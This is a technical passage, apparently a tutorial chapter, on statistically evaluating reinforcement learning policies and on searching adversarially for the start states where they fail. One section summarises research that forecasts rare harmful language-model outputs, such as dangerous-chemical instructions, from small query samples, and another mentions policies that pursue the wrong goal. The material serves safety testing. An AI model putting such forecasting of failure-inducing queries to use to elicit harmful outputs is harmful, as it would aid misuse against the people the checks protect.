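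## Estimating averages and tails from sampled starts

When a start has too many variables to cover, a tester can still draw starts at random from $\rho$ and estimate the average score, or the share of starts that score badly. The precision of these estimates depends on the number of starts drawn and the spread of the scores, but not on the number of start variables. With the same spread of scores, a thousand random starts therefore give equally precise estimates for Hopper, which has 12 start variables, and Pendulum, which has two. However, the tester can't use these estimates to predict how a particular untested start will score.

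### Dividing the budget

Suppose the tester draws $n$ starts, runs $m$ episodes from each and averages all the returns. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the returns from one start, which comes from chance during the episode. The variance of the estimated average is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{nm}.$$

Extra starts reduce both terms of the variance, while extra repeats reduce only the second. For a fixed total of $N = nm$ episodes, with $m$ episodes from each of $n$ starts, the variance equals $(m\,\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2])/N$, which never decreases as $m$ grows. Running one episode from each start is therefore the best design for estimating the average. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves this for language models that answer a set of prompts.

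The table shows the standard error, which is the square root of this variance, for three ways of allocating 1,000 episodes. Policy A fails from 2% of starts, and policy C has a 2% chance of failing from every start. The last column uses an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) in which the probability of success is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 across starts, so $\mathrm{Var}(V) = 1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = 1/6$.

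| Design | Policy A | Policy C | Miller's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 starts, 1 episode each | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 100 starts, 10 episodes each | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.032 |
| 10 starts, 100 episodes each | 0.042 | 0.004 | 0.092 |

Repeating episodes from the same start doesn't improve the estimate for A, since each start always gives the same return, but for C it helps as much as sampling new starts. In Miller's example, running a second episode from each start cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of starts instead takes the same number of episodes as running that second episode and halves the variance.

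Repeats can pay off when each new start has a cost of its own. If it costs $c_s$ to set up a start and $c_e$ to run an episode, the best number of repeats is

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_e}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(V)}}.$$

Suppose a simulator takes 40 seconds to build a new kitchen and 5 seconds to run an episode in it. In Miller's example, $m^*$ is then 4, and the variance is a third lower than with one episode per kitchen for the same computing time. The term $c_s$ should include only the time saved by reusing a start. On a real robot, somebody may have to put the objects back after every episode anyway, so reusing a start would save no time.

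The tester won't know the two variances beforehand, but a small trial with two episodes from each start is enough to estimate them. The covariance between the first and second returns, taken over the starts, estimates $\mathrm{Var}(V)$. Subtracting this from the total variance of the returns estimates the variance due to luck.

Estimating performance from one particular start requires repeated episodes from that start, because episodes from other starts don't measure it. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time from some start, the standard error of the estimated success rate is 9.5 percentage points after 10 episodes and 3 after 100. A tester who wants to estimate both average performance and performance from particular starts should probably run most episodes from different starts, one each, and use the rest to repeat a few starts.

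### An interval for the average

To put an interval around the average, the tester first averages the returns from each start, which leaves one number per start. If $\bar{V}$ is the mean of these $n$ numbers and $s_V$ is their standard deviation, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar{V} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_V}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 1,000 starts, the interval for A would typically be about 0.931 ± 0.008.

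Treating all $nm$ returns as independent understates the uncertainty. With 100 starts and 10 episodes from each, it would again give ±0.008 for A instead of the correct ±0.026. Miller similarly found that the standard error on a reading test for language models tripled after allowing for the many questions that share a passage. Starts can also come in groups. Lan and colleagues took five starts from each of a stranger's episodes. Starts from the same episode may well resemble each other, so it would be safer to count their 500 starts as 100 groups.

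The interval also covers only what the tester varied. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) tested a language model controlling robots on 54 task variants, with 50 episodes of each. The researchers then drew random subsets with six episodes per variant. The subsets' scores averaged 34.59, and the middle 95% ranged from 30.65 to 38.51. That range reflects chance in which episodes were drawn from the same 54 variants, and doesn't include the variation that a new set of variants would add.

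Random sampling can also miss rare failures. With 50 random starts, there is a 36% chance that none falls in A's failing strip. Every score is then 0.95, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula gives a zero-width interval at 0.95, which excludes the true average of 0.931.

Hoeffding's inequality avoids this by using the range of possible scores instead of their measured spread. If scores must lie between $a$ and $b$, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the true average is at least

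$$\bar{V} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For scores between 0 and 1 and 1,000 starts, the allowance at 95% confidence is 0.039, so the tester could claim an average of at least about 0.892 for A. The bound holds for any distribution of scores, but it becomes useless when the range is wide. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as part of an acceptance test for policies that a vendor supplies as a black box. One policy in the paper had a mean return of 21.72 over 10,000 episodes, but the lower bound was −278.27, which would hardly help anyone decide whether to accept the policy. The gap implies that the calculation allowed for returns spanning about 20,000.

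### Comparing policies from the same starts

Two policies are easier to compare if both run from the same starts. The tester takes the difference between their scores at each start and puts an interval around the mean difference. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V_1) + \mathrm{Var}(V_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V_1, V_2)}{n}$$

when the episodes contain no luck. Hard starts tend to lower both scores, which makes the covariance positive, and the difference cancels out this shared part. If the two variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller works through this case and gives the reduction as one third, but his formula gives one half.)

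Suppose a second policy is like A but has a wider failing strip, which covers 3% of starts, including A's 2%. The average scores differ by 0.0095. If each policy is tested on its own 1,000 starts, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±0.013, so the tester can't tell which policy is better. Testing both on the same 1,000 starts reduces the interval to ±0.006, which is narrow enough to tell that A is better. The policies disagree on only 1% of starts, and a list of those starts shows where to look for the cause.

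Pairing wouldn't help in comparing A with B, because B scores 0.90 from every start and there is no shared variation to cancel. If episodes involve chance after the start, giving both policies the same random seed can also cancel some of that variation, although the effect may fade once the policies have taken different actions.

The same idea can link a simulator to a real robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines whether many simulated tests can supplement a few real ones without invalidating the conclusions. One way is to simulate each real test as well, measure the average gap between the real and simulated scores, and add that gap to the average score from a much larger set of simulated tests. If the two scores agree closely from start to start, a few real tests are enough to measure the gap. Otherwise, the interval is wide but still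 valid.

### Bounding the share of failures

If none of $N$ independent random starts fails, the failing region can still have positive probability, but it is unlikely to be large. The chance of missing it, $(1-p)^N$, is only 5% when its probability is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

With 1,000 sampled starts and no failures, a tester can claim at 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of starts fail. Claiming at most one failure in a billion would take about three billion starts with no failures. If the same start can succeed or fail by chance, the bound applies to the share of episodes that fail, and the tester can't tell from it whether a few starts account for all the failures.

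The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to cases where some episodes fail. With $k$ failures in $N$ episodes, the bound is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures is $\delta$. GS and colleagues list the number of episodes needed to show, at 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time.

| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
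|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

A policy whose failure rate is close to the limit takes many episodes to certify. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes, where failing meant missing the goal or breaking the safety budget too often. The upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%, so the policy did not pass. GS and colleagues were testing each policy under nine noise settings and wanted 90% confidence in all nine results together, so they allowed each bound a ninth of the 10% chance of error. If they had tested only this setting, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed. Testers should decide how many claims they will make before they look at the results.

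GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. That saves time, but the table assumes that the tester fixed the number of episodes in advance. Suppose the tester passes a policy if it has no failures in 45 episodes, at most one in 77, or at most two in 105, and continues to the next check only if the policy hasn't passed. If the policy fails exactly 5% of the time, each check alone has at most a 10% chance of passing it, but the chance that it passes at least one is about 18%.

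Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, use intervals that stay valid no matter when the tester decides to stop. They study ordinary programs, but their method also applies to a deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator, which is a program that takes the starting state as input. They also reduce the number of runs needed by combining sampling with proof. In one example, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of normal use. A solver proves that inputs below 50 are safe, so the tester can sample only from the rest. A thousand failure-free runs there would bound the overall failure rate at $0.0057 \times 0.003$, or about 0.0017%, compared with 0.3% if the runs were sampled from all inputs.

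### What the lowest score shows

Testers can also make a claim about low scores without choosing a threshold first. With 59 random starts, they can say at 95% confidence that another random start has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the lowest score observed. The claim is wrong only if all 59 starts missed the worst 5%, which has a probability of $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. Lowering the 5% bound to 1% takes 299 starts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

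This works for any number of variables and needs no Lipschitz constant, but it doesn't limit how low the remaining few per cent of starts can score. There is a 30% chance that 59 random starts all miss A's failing strip. The tester would then report that at most 5% of starts score below 0.95. This is true, since only 2% do, but the tester would not know that those starts all score 0.

A tester who plans to use the second-lowest score, perhaps to avoid basing a claim on a single odd start, needs 93 starts for the same statement. It is also possible to bound the share of starts that score below each threshold, for all thresholds at once, but these bounds are looser. With 1,000 starts, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives 95% confidence that the true share is at most 3.9 percentage points higher than the observed share at every threshold. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning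 Policy?* (2024) calls the usual bounds of this kind loose and develops tighter ones for robots that a tester can run only a few times.

These statements about starts hold only if each start's value is measured without noise. If each score is the return of a single episode, which depends partly on chance, the 59-start claim applies to episodes rather than starts.

### The average over the worst starts

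The lowest score depends on a single start, while the average can be high even when 2% of starts end in failure. The tail average, usually called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a term from finance, is the mean value over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of starts and lies between the two. For A and $\alpha = 5\%$, the worst starts are the 2% that score 0 and another 3% that score 0.95, so the tail average is $0.03 \times 0.95/0.05 = 0.57$. For B it is 0.90.

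| Worst fraction of starts | Tail average of A | Tail average of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 38% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100% (ordinary average) | 0.931 | 0.90 |

The tail average is also the lowest average the policy can have if the real starting distribution makes no start more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as under $\rho$. This meaning is more useful for someone who doubts the starting distribution. The lowest average comes from raising the probabilities of the worst starts to this limit until they add up to 1. These starts are exactly the worst fraction $\alpha$ under $\rho$, all scaled up by the same factor, so their average is the tail average. At $\alpha = 5\%$, starts can become up to 20 times as likely. A's failing strip then has a probability of 40%, and the average is $0.60 \times 0.95 = 0.57$, as before.

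This also explains the 38% row. The ranking of A and B flips when the strip becomes about 2.6 times as common, and $1/0.38$ is about 2.6. At $\alpha = 1$, no change is allowed, so the tail average equals the ordinary one. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the tail average falls to the worst-case score $W$, except that bad starts whose total probability is zero do not affect it.

To estimate the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of starts, the tester sorts the $n$ scores and averages the lowest $\alpha n$. With 1,000 starts and $\alpha = 5\%$, this uses only 50 scores, and the result for A has a standard error of 0.084. That is 20 times the standard error of A's average over all 1,000 scores, so matching that precision would take 400 times as many starts.

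Some methods apply CVaR at every step of an episode instead of once to the starts. This iterated CVaR measures something different from CVaR over starts and is much harder to estimate. The error bound in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) contains powers of $1/\alpha$ that rise with the number of steps left. With ten steps and $\alpha = 5\%$, the largest power is $20^9$, or about 500 billion. Actual errors may be far smaller, but a bound that large is not useful.

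A report should also state whether the tail consists of starts or episodes. Policy C has the same value from every start, so its tail average over starts is 0.931. But the worst 5% of its episodes have a mean return of 0.57, the same as A's.

### The bias of a noisy minimum

Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time from each of 100 starts, and the tester runs 10 episodes from each. The chance of 6 or fewer successes from any given start is only 1.3%, but at least one of the 100 starts will have a result that low in 72% of evaluations. The lowest success rate the tester sees is about 61% on average, so the tester could easily report a weak start even though the policy does equally well from all of them.

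The reason is that the tester picks the start partly for its bad luck. In symbols, if $\hat{V}_i$ is an unbiased estimate of the value from start $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat{V}_i\big] \le \min_i \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{V}_i\big].$$

More repeats reduce the bias slowly. With 100 episodes per start, the lowest rate would still average about 82%. The tail average over starts has the same bias when the values are noisy. The true minimum over the tested starts can't be lower than $W$, but it can be higher, because the worst start may not be among them. Noise therefore tends to make the observed minimum too low, while missing the worst start tends to make it too high, so a noisy minimum is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case score.

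The remedy is to rerun the chosen starts with fresh random seeds and report only the new results. In the example, the tester might take the five lowest starts and run 200 new episodes from each. All five would come back near 90%, give or take about 2 points. If one had a true success rate of 60%, it would come back near 60%. (The lowest of the five new results is still a minimum, but on average it would be only about 2.5 points too low.)

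In the rerun, the tester should pool the new episodes into one estimate instead of splitting them into several checks. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared the two approaches for finding prompts that a language model rarely answers correctly. One rule flagged a prompt if at most 12 of its 128 answers were correct. The other split the answers into four blocks of 32 and flagged the prompt only if every block had at most 3 correct. Both rules used the same answers and the same 9.375% cut-off, but the pooled rule flagged a more reproducible set of prompts.

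Choosing the best of several noisy results creates the opposite bias. In *SEAR* (2026), an AI agent repeatedly revises a robot's policy, and the system keeps the version with the highest score on ten validation starts. The best of three attempts chosen this way was often the one that had overfitted those ten starts. The paper applies the same remedy by reporting separate test scores. A tester should also run separate tests on starts found by a search, including one guided by a learned failure predictor.

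### Reweighting to another distribution

The tester may learn after the test that deployment starts follow a different distribution, $\rho'$. If the episodes were expensive, it is worth reusing them. Each start gets the weight $w(s) = \rho'(s)/\rho(s)$, and the new average is

$$\frac{\sum_i w(s_i)\,V^\pi(s_i)}{\sum_i w(s_i)}.$$

Suppose 20% of starts in use will fall in A's failing strip, instead of 2%. Starts inside the strip get a weight of 10, and starts outside get $0.8/0.98 = 0.82$. A's average drops from 0.931 to 0.76, while B's stays at 0.90.

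Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because a few starts now count for much more than the rest. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(s_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(s_i)^2}.$$

Here it is about 38% of $n$, so 1,000 starts count as about 377.

This measure depends only on the weights, and it is too optimistic for A because the starts with large weights are also the ones where A's score is different. Only about 20 of the 1,000 starts are in the strip, and their exact number strongly affects the result. The standard error is 0.034, about what 120 starts drawn directly from $\rho'$ would give. If the new distribution changes only the shares of a few known regions, it is better to average each region separately and weight the averages by the new shares. For A this gives $0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76$, with no error as long as at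 least one start landed in each region.

Reweighting can't add starts that the test had no chance of drawing. For example, Mountain Car's default starts all have a velocity of 0, so reweighting them can't measure performance when the car starts in motion.

A tester who suspects that failures are concentrated in a small region can draw many starts from it, then weight them down to get an unbiased estimate of the average under $\rho$. This is importance sampling. Ray and Thakkar list it among the standard ways of measuring rare failures, along with methods that learn where to sample and methods that split a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. If the suspicion is wrong, the few sampled failures from elsewhere get large weights, and the estimate can be less accurate than one from ordinary sampling.

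### When nobody knows the new distribution

Reweighting requires someone to specify $\rho'$. In *Robust Batch Policy Learning in Markov Decision Processes*, Qi and Liao (2020) instead train a policy to do well under a set of distributions. They consider never-ending tasks in which each policy eventually visits states in fixed long-run proportions, wherever it starts. They score a policy by its lowest average reward over all state distributions within a distance $c$ of those proportions. The distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

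The starting distribution affects how often the policy visits each state early in a run. As the run gets longer, the share of visits to each state approaches its long-run proportion. If the run is long enough, the average reward from a given starting distribution is therefore inside the set, so it is at least the lowest value in the set. This is not guaranteed for runs that are too short.

If an opponent may move a share $c$ of the probability, the worst choice is to take it from the states with the highest rewards and put it on the state with the lowest. Qi and Liao prove that the resulting score is

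$$c\,R_{\min} + (1-c)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-c}(R),$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward and the second term is the mean reward over the worst share $1-c$ of the time. Since the first term is the same for every policy, training only has to maximize the second. The tail here is a tail of rewards along the run, not of values over starts.

They tried the method on a simulated system with two state variables and two actions, training on 25 recorded runs of 24 steps each. They compared it with two existing methods that don't account for changes in the distribution. When test runs started from the same normal distribution as the training runs, all the policies did about equally well. When the starts came from a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which produces far more extreme values, the robust policies had higher average rewards over 50 to 100 steps.

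This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the simulation, each step multiplies the first variable by a factor equal to a quarter of the second variable plus or minus 3/4, multiplies the second by a similar factor, and then adds a little noise. Once both variables are larger than about 7 in size, they keep growing whichever action the policy chooses. The t-distribution makes such starts much more likely, and a few of them could dominate an average over 1,000 test runs. The theory also assumes that rewards are bounded and that every policy has the same lowest reward, but the simulation's rewards are unbounded.

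The method can't protect a policy whose start has permanent effects. If a robot starts badly, falls over and the episode ends, it has no long-run proportions to settle into. The tester also has to choose $c$. At $c = 0$ the score is the ordinary long-run average, and at $c = 1$ it is $R_{\min}$ for every policy, so it can't be used to compare them.

### Forecasting the worst of a million starts

A policy that passes a test with a thousand starts may face a million in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use the smaller test to predict the worst cases at the larger scale. They study language models, so a query takes the place of a start. For each query, they measure the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows an unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. $p$ can be informative even when no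 bad answer has appeared.

Jones and colleagues take the ten test queries with the highest $p$ and convert each probability to $-\ln(-\ln p)$. According to extreme value theory, the tail of a distribution can take only certain shapes under fairly general conditions. If the tail is the Gumbel type, the converted scores lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. They fit that line and extend it.

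Suppose that the top 1% of queries start at $p = 10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% at $p = 10^{-3}$, so that $-\ln p$ halves from 13.8 to 6.9. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a $p$ of about 0.03, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 0.18. A test with 1,000 queries might well have produced no bad answers.

Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with the actual highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 further queries. For requests about dangerous substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten. The simpler method's forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs, and low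 forecasts are the dangerous errors in a safety test.

The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. People who deliberately look for weaknesses would break that assumption. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries rank highest. Jones and colleagues checked them only for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test.

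Before applying this method to a reinforcement learning policy, a tester should check that failure probability varies gradually across starting states. Policy A has a failure probability of 1 inside its strip and 0 everywhere else. If 100 random starts all miss the strip, which happens 13% of the time, every measured probability is 0 and there is no trend to extrapolate. For a robot like Hopper, a tester could instead record how close the torso came to the limit in each episode and extrapolate from those distances, if falls are more extreme versions of the near misses.

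Another obstacle is the number of episodes needed. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate $p$ directly from the language model's output probabilities. Someone testing a robot has to estimate it by counting failures, and measuring a failure probability of one in 10,000 from a single start takes tens of thousands of episodes.

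## Searching for the worst starting state

To find out how badly a policy can do, a tester can choose starts from which the policy seems likely to do badly, instead of drawing them at random. Researchers call these adversarial starts and the program that picks them the adversary. The result no longer depends on the starting distribution $\rho$, so a start that comes up once in a billion episodes counts as much as one that comes up daily, as long as both are in the start set $S_0$.

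### What a search can establish

The policy's value from any start the tester tries is an upper bound on the worst-case score, since $W(\pi) \le V^\pi(s)$ for every start $s$. If the value from one start is 0.3, $W(\pi)$ is at most 0.3, and more searching can lower that bound but not raise it. The search doesn't give a lower bound. Even if it finds no value below 0.8, $W(\pi)$ could still be 0, because the tester may not have tried the worst start.

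AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) gives this kind of one-sided evidence for policies that face an opponent. The policies did well on average against ordinary opponents but extremely badly against opponents chosen to exploit them. The researchers recommend attacking safety-critical policies this way, because each successful attack proves that the policy can lose by at least that much.

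Finding no failures may also mean that the tester didn't search hard enough. DeepMind (2019) says that many machine learning models, mostly image classifiers, looked robust under weak attacks but had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones. A sensible check is to plant a failure, for example by making the policy do nothing from one small box of starting states, and count how often the same search finds it. This still doesn't give a lower bound on the policy's performance, but it shows whether the search could have found a failure of that size.

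### Lowest return or largest shortfall

The tester also has to decide what the search should minimise. Suppose that there are only two starts:

| Start | Best achievable value | Policy's value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A search for the lowest return picks the first start. No policy could do better there, so the tester learns something about the task but nothing about the policy's mistakes. A search for the largest gap between the policy's return and the best possible return picks the second start, where the policy gets less than half of what was available.

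Someone deciding whether to put a robot in a warehouse needs to know the lowest return, because a fall does the same damage whether or not a better policy could have prevented it. Deciding what to fix requires the largest shortfall instead, because if the start set contains many starts where every policy does badly, a good search for low returns will find only those.

Researchers who generate training environments encountered this problem early. In *Learning to Design Games* (2017), an agent has to cross a maze from the north-west corner to the south-east in as few steps as possible, while an adversary arranges the walls to make the agent take as many as possible. The adversary would do best by walling off the exit, so the designer has to forbid that.

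In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, a method that searches for environments where one agent does worse than another, instead of environments where an agent's return is low. One network builds an environment, and two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve it. The builder's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. An unsolvable maze gives the builder no reward because both agents fail, so the reward favors mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

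Google Research's *PAIRED* (2021) reports that an agent trained on many mazes with random obstacles could not find the goal in a simple four-room layout, because it had not learned to walk around walls. The random generator could have produced such walls but rarely did.

More recently, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) applied the same idea to policies that competently pursue the wrong goal. The idea suits cases like the CoinRun player that ran past the coin. When the coin is within reach, that player scores 0 out of an available 10, the largest shortfall the game allows. The shortfall is 0 if the coin is out of reach, so the search skips those starting states.

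### When nobody knows the best value

Calculating the shortfall requires the best achievable value, which testers seldom know. As in the widening test, they can instead use the best score that any other policy gets from the same start. PAIRED uses its antagonist's score this way. If every available policy fails, success from that start may be impossible, or the policies may all share a weakness.

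Alternatively, the tester can limit the search to starting states that another policy has already survived. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, where a simulated humanoid has to stand without falling. They ran a separately trained policy 100,000 times, discarded the episodes that ended in a fall and the first ten seconds of the rest, and took about 60 million starting poses from what remained.

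A tester with no second policy can compare starts with one another. In one example from *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) use their open-source testing tool to look for Cart Pole starts from which a policy fails even though it succeeds from a harder one. They made starts easier by reducing the pole's angle from the vertical, and found more than 100 such failures. This method only works if the changed start really is easier. A smaller angle helps if the pole starts at rest. But if the pole is already swinging back towards upright, starting it closer to upright at the same speed can make it overshoot, leaving the policy more to correct.

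The best value is known in a few tasks, including Connect Four, which is a solved game. Gross and colleagues also tested a Connect Four policy that plays second, with the opponent's first disc in each of the seven columns. The policy always won after four of these openings and always lost after the other three. These are the only seven starts, so the search is complete, and the policy's worst-case score against that opponent is a certain loss. The second player can force a win if the first disc goes into any of the four outer columns, or a draw if it goes next to the centre. The policy lost when the disc was in column 1, 2 or 5 (numbered from 0 to 6), so all three losses were avoidable.

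### Search methods

Local search with random restarts is the simplest method. The tester runs the policy from a random starting state, then moves the start a short distance in a random direction and runs the policy again. If the return is lower, the tester keeps the new start, and otherwise goes back to the old one. After a set number of moves that fail to lower the return, the tester halves the step length. Once the steps are tiny, the tester records the result and begins again from a new random start. The restarts are necessary because each search ends at a local minimum, which may not be the lowest return overall.

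Whether this beats random sampling depends on the number of start variables. Suppose the failing cube again has side 0.2, and the value slopes down towards it from everywhere inside a larger cube of side 0.5. With six variables, one random start in 64 lands in the larger cube, so 191 restarts give a 95% chance of finding the failure. At 50 episodes per descent, that is about 9,600 episodes, compared with 47,000 for random sampling. With 12 variables and 100 episodes per descent, descent takes about 1.2 million episodes and random sampling takes 730 million. With one variable, descent needs five restarts, or 250 episodes, while random sampling needs only 14 episodes.

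Small changes also work when the starting state is a whole environment. ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), generates training environments for an agent. According to The Decoder, it adds or replaces walls in a maze, or changes the steps in a walking course, and keeps the changed version if its regret is still high. Agents trained this way in 15 by 15 mazes solved more than half of the 51 by 51 test mazes. They solved 7% or 8% of the 101 by 101 mazes, compared with 4% for agents trained on random mazes.

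An evolutionary search works on many starts at once. The tester runs the policy from, for example, 100 random starts and keeps those with the lowest scores. The tester then mixes the values of pairs of these starts to make new ones, and adds small random changes to keep them from becoming too alike. The tester runs the new starts, keeps the lowest scorers and repeats. The method doesn't need gradients and can handle a mixture of continuous variables, such as speed, and discrete ones, such as the lane a car starts in. But it needs many episodes, since ten rounds of 100 starts take a thousand.

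Bayesian optimisation needs fewer episodes, which helps when each one is slow or expensive to run. The tester fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the starts tried so far. For any untested start $s$, the model gives a predicted value $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ that grows with distance from the tested starts. The tester runs the start with the lowest $\mu(s) - 2\sigma(s)$ next, then refits the model. A start with a prediction of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.3, so the tester runs it before a start with a prediction of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which scores 0.4. This works best when there are only a handful of starting variables and the value changes smoothly with them. If a narrow strip of failing starts lies between two tested starts, the model will predict too high a value there, with a small standard deviation.

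If the tester has a differentiable simulator, or has trained a neural network to imitate the environment, calculus gives the direction directly. With a deterministic policy and model, and rewards written as a function of the state, the slope of the return is

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial s_0} = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \frac{\partial r_t}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial s_0}.$$

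The tester moves the start a little way against this slope and repeats. A single calculation covers all the variables at once, so the tester doesn't have to guess which way to move, as in a local search. The method works poorly when nearby trajectories separate quickly, because the long product becomes enormous for the same reason the Lipschitz constant does. The slope is then useful only for starts a tiny distance away.

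Some changes also have no slope because they are all-or-nothing, such as whether a wall blocks a cell of a maze. *Learning to Design Games* includes a second kind of maze with "soft" walls, where each cell has a probability of blocking the agent, and the adversary can change those probabilities gradually. A tester who smooths a task in this way, or uses a learned model of it, has to use the original simulator to rerun any failure the search finds, because the failure may occur only in the smoothed or learned version.

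Fuzzing comes from software testing, where it means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs. To fuzz a policy, the tester keeps a pool of starting states, picks one, alters it at random and runs the policy from it. The altered start joins the pool if it led to a lower return or to unfamiliar behaviour. MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for policies, builds a model of the state sequences from earlier runs to detect unfamiliar ones, so it can make some progress even when all the returns are the same.

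Gross and colleagues compared three of these approaches on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land softly on a flat pad. They tested a well-trained, publicly available policy on a fixed landscape, varying only the initial push on the craft from −1,000 to 1,000 on each of two axes. The policy landed safely from most of these starts. An evolutionary search and a version of MDPFuzz without its model of familiar behaviour each found particular clusters of failures. In random testing, by contrast, the policy was especially unsafe when the push was down and to the right. Because the apparent location of the failing region depended on the method, it seems worth running a random sample alongside any guided search.

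### Giving the search a direction

All the guided methods need scores that differ from one start to the next. With policy A, a local search that begins outside the failing strip gets 0.95 wherever it steps, an evolutionary search has no basis for choosing between parents, and a gradient search finds a slope of zero. All three then become complicated forms of random sampling. The same happens with any pass/fail score when failures are rare.

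If the tester can define a graded distance to failure, it can show which passing episodes came closest to failing. For Hopper, which fails at a height of 0.7, the tester could use the lowest height in each episode. If the robot passes from two starts but sinks to 1.15 in one episode and 0.75 in the other, the second start is more worth exploring.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) build a graded score for driving in *Dynasto*. They test controllers in a two-dimensional motorway simulator, where one other car acts as the adversary. When both cars are in the same lane, the safe distance between them is

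$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2 \times 5} + 0.2\,v_f + 5,$$

where $v_f$ is the speed of the car behind and $v_l$ that of the car in front, in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 5 metres per second squared, the second for a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and the third is a margin of 5 metres. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 10 metres. If the car behind does 29 and the one in front 20, it is about 55 metres.

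At each time step, the adversary earns the fraction by which the actual distance falls short of the safe one. At equal speeds of 25, it earns 0.2 for a gap of 8 metres and 0.4 for a gap of 6 metres. This lets the search distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass long before it has caused a crash. The adversary earns another 30 points for a crash that counts as the controller's fault. That is more than the 20 points it would earn if the controller followed at half the safe distance for a full episode of 40 steps, the maximum length.

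Graded scores can mislead too. A robot that crouches to keep its balance will look close to falling when it isn't. The tester should use the graded score to decide where to search and the original pass/fail rule to count failures.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato and colleagues kept the pass/fail score and used data from training to guide the search. Their final humanoid policy typically fell in about one episode in 110,000, after training on fewer than 300,000 episodes. Fitting a model to predict which starts make it fall would require many falls, and therefore far more episodes than training did. But earlier versions of the policy had fallen much more often, and the training run had already recorded their starts and outcomes.

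They trained a network on those records to estimate the failure probability $f(s)$ from each start $s$. Its inputs were the start, how far training had progressed and how much random noise training added to the actions. They left out records from the beginning of training, when the policy failed from nearly any start. For the humanoid, the predictor compares a new pose with the 32 most similar poses in the records. If none is close, its estimate moves towards one half, so unfamiliar poses count as risky.

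The search itself has three steps:

1. Draw 10,000 random starts without running the policy, which costs almost nothing.
2. Run one episode from the start with the highest predicted failure probability.
3. If the policy succeeds, repeat with 10,000 new starts.

Each time, the adversary draws a new random batch of starts and runs the one with the highest predicted failure probability. This spreads the search over different starts, which helps because the predictor is only an estimate and its highest prediction overall may be wrong. If the true failure probabilities were known, the fastest way to find a failure would be to keep running the start with the highest one.

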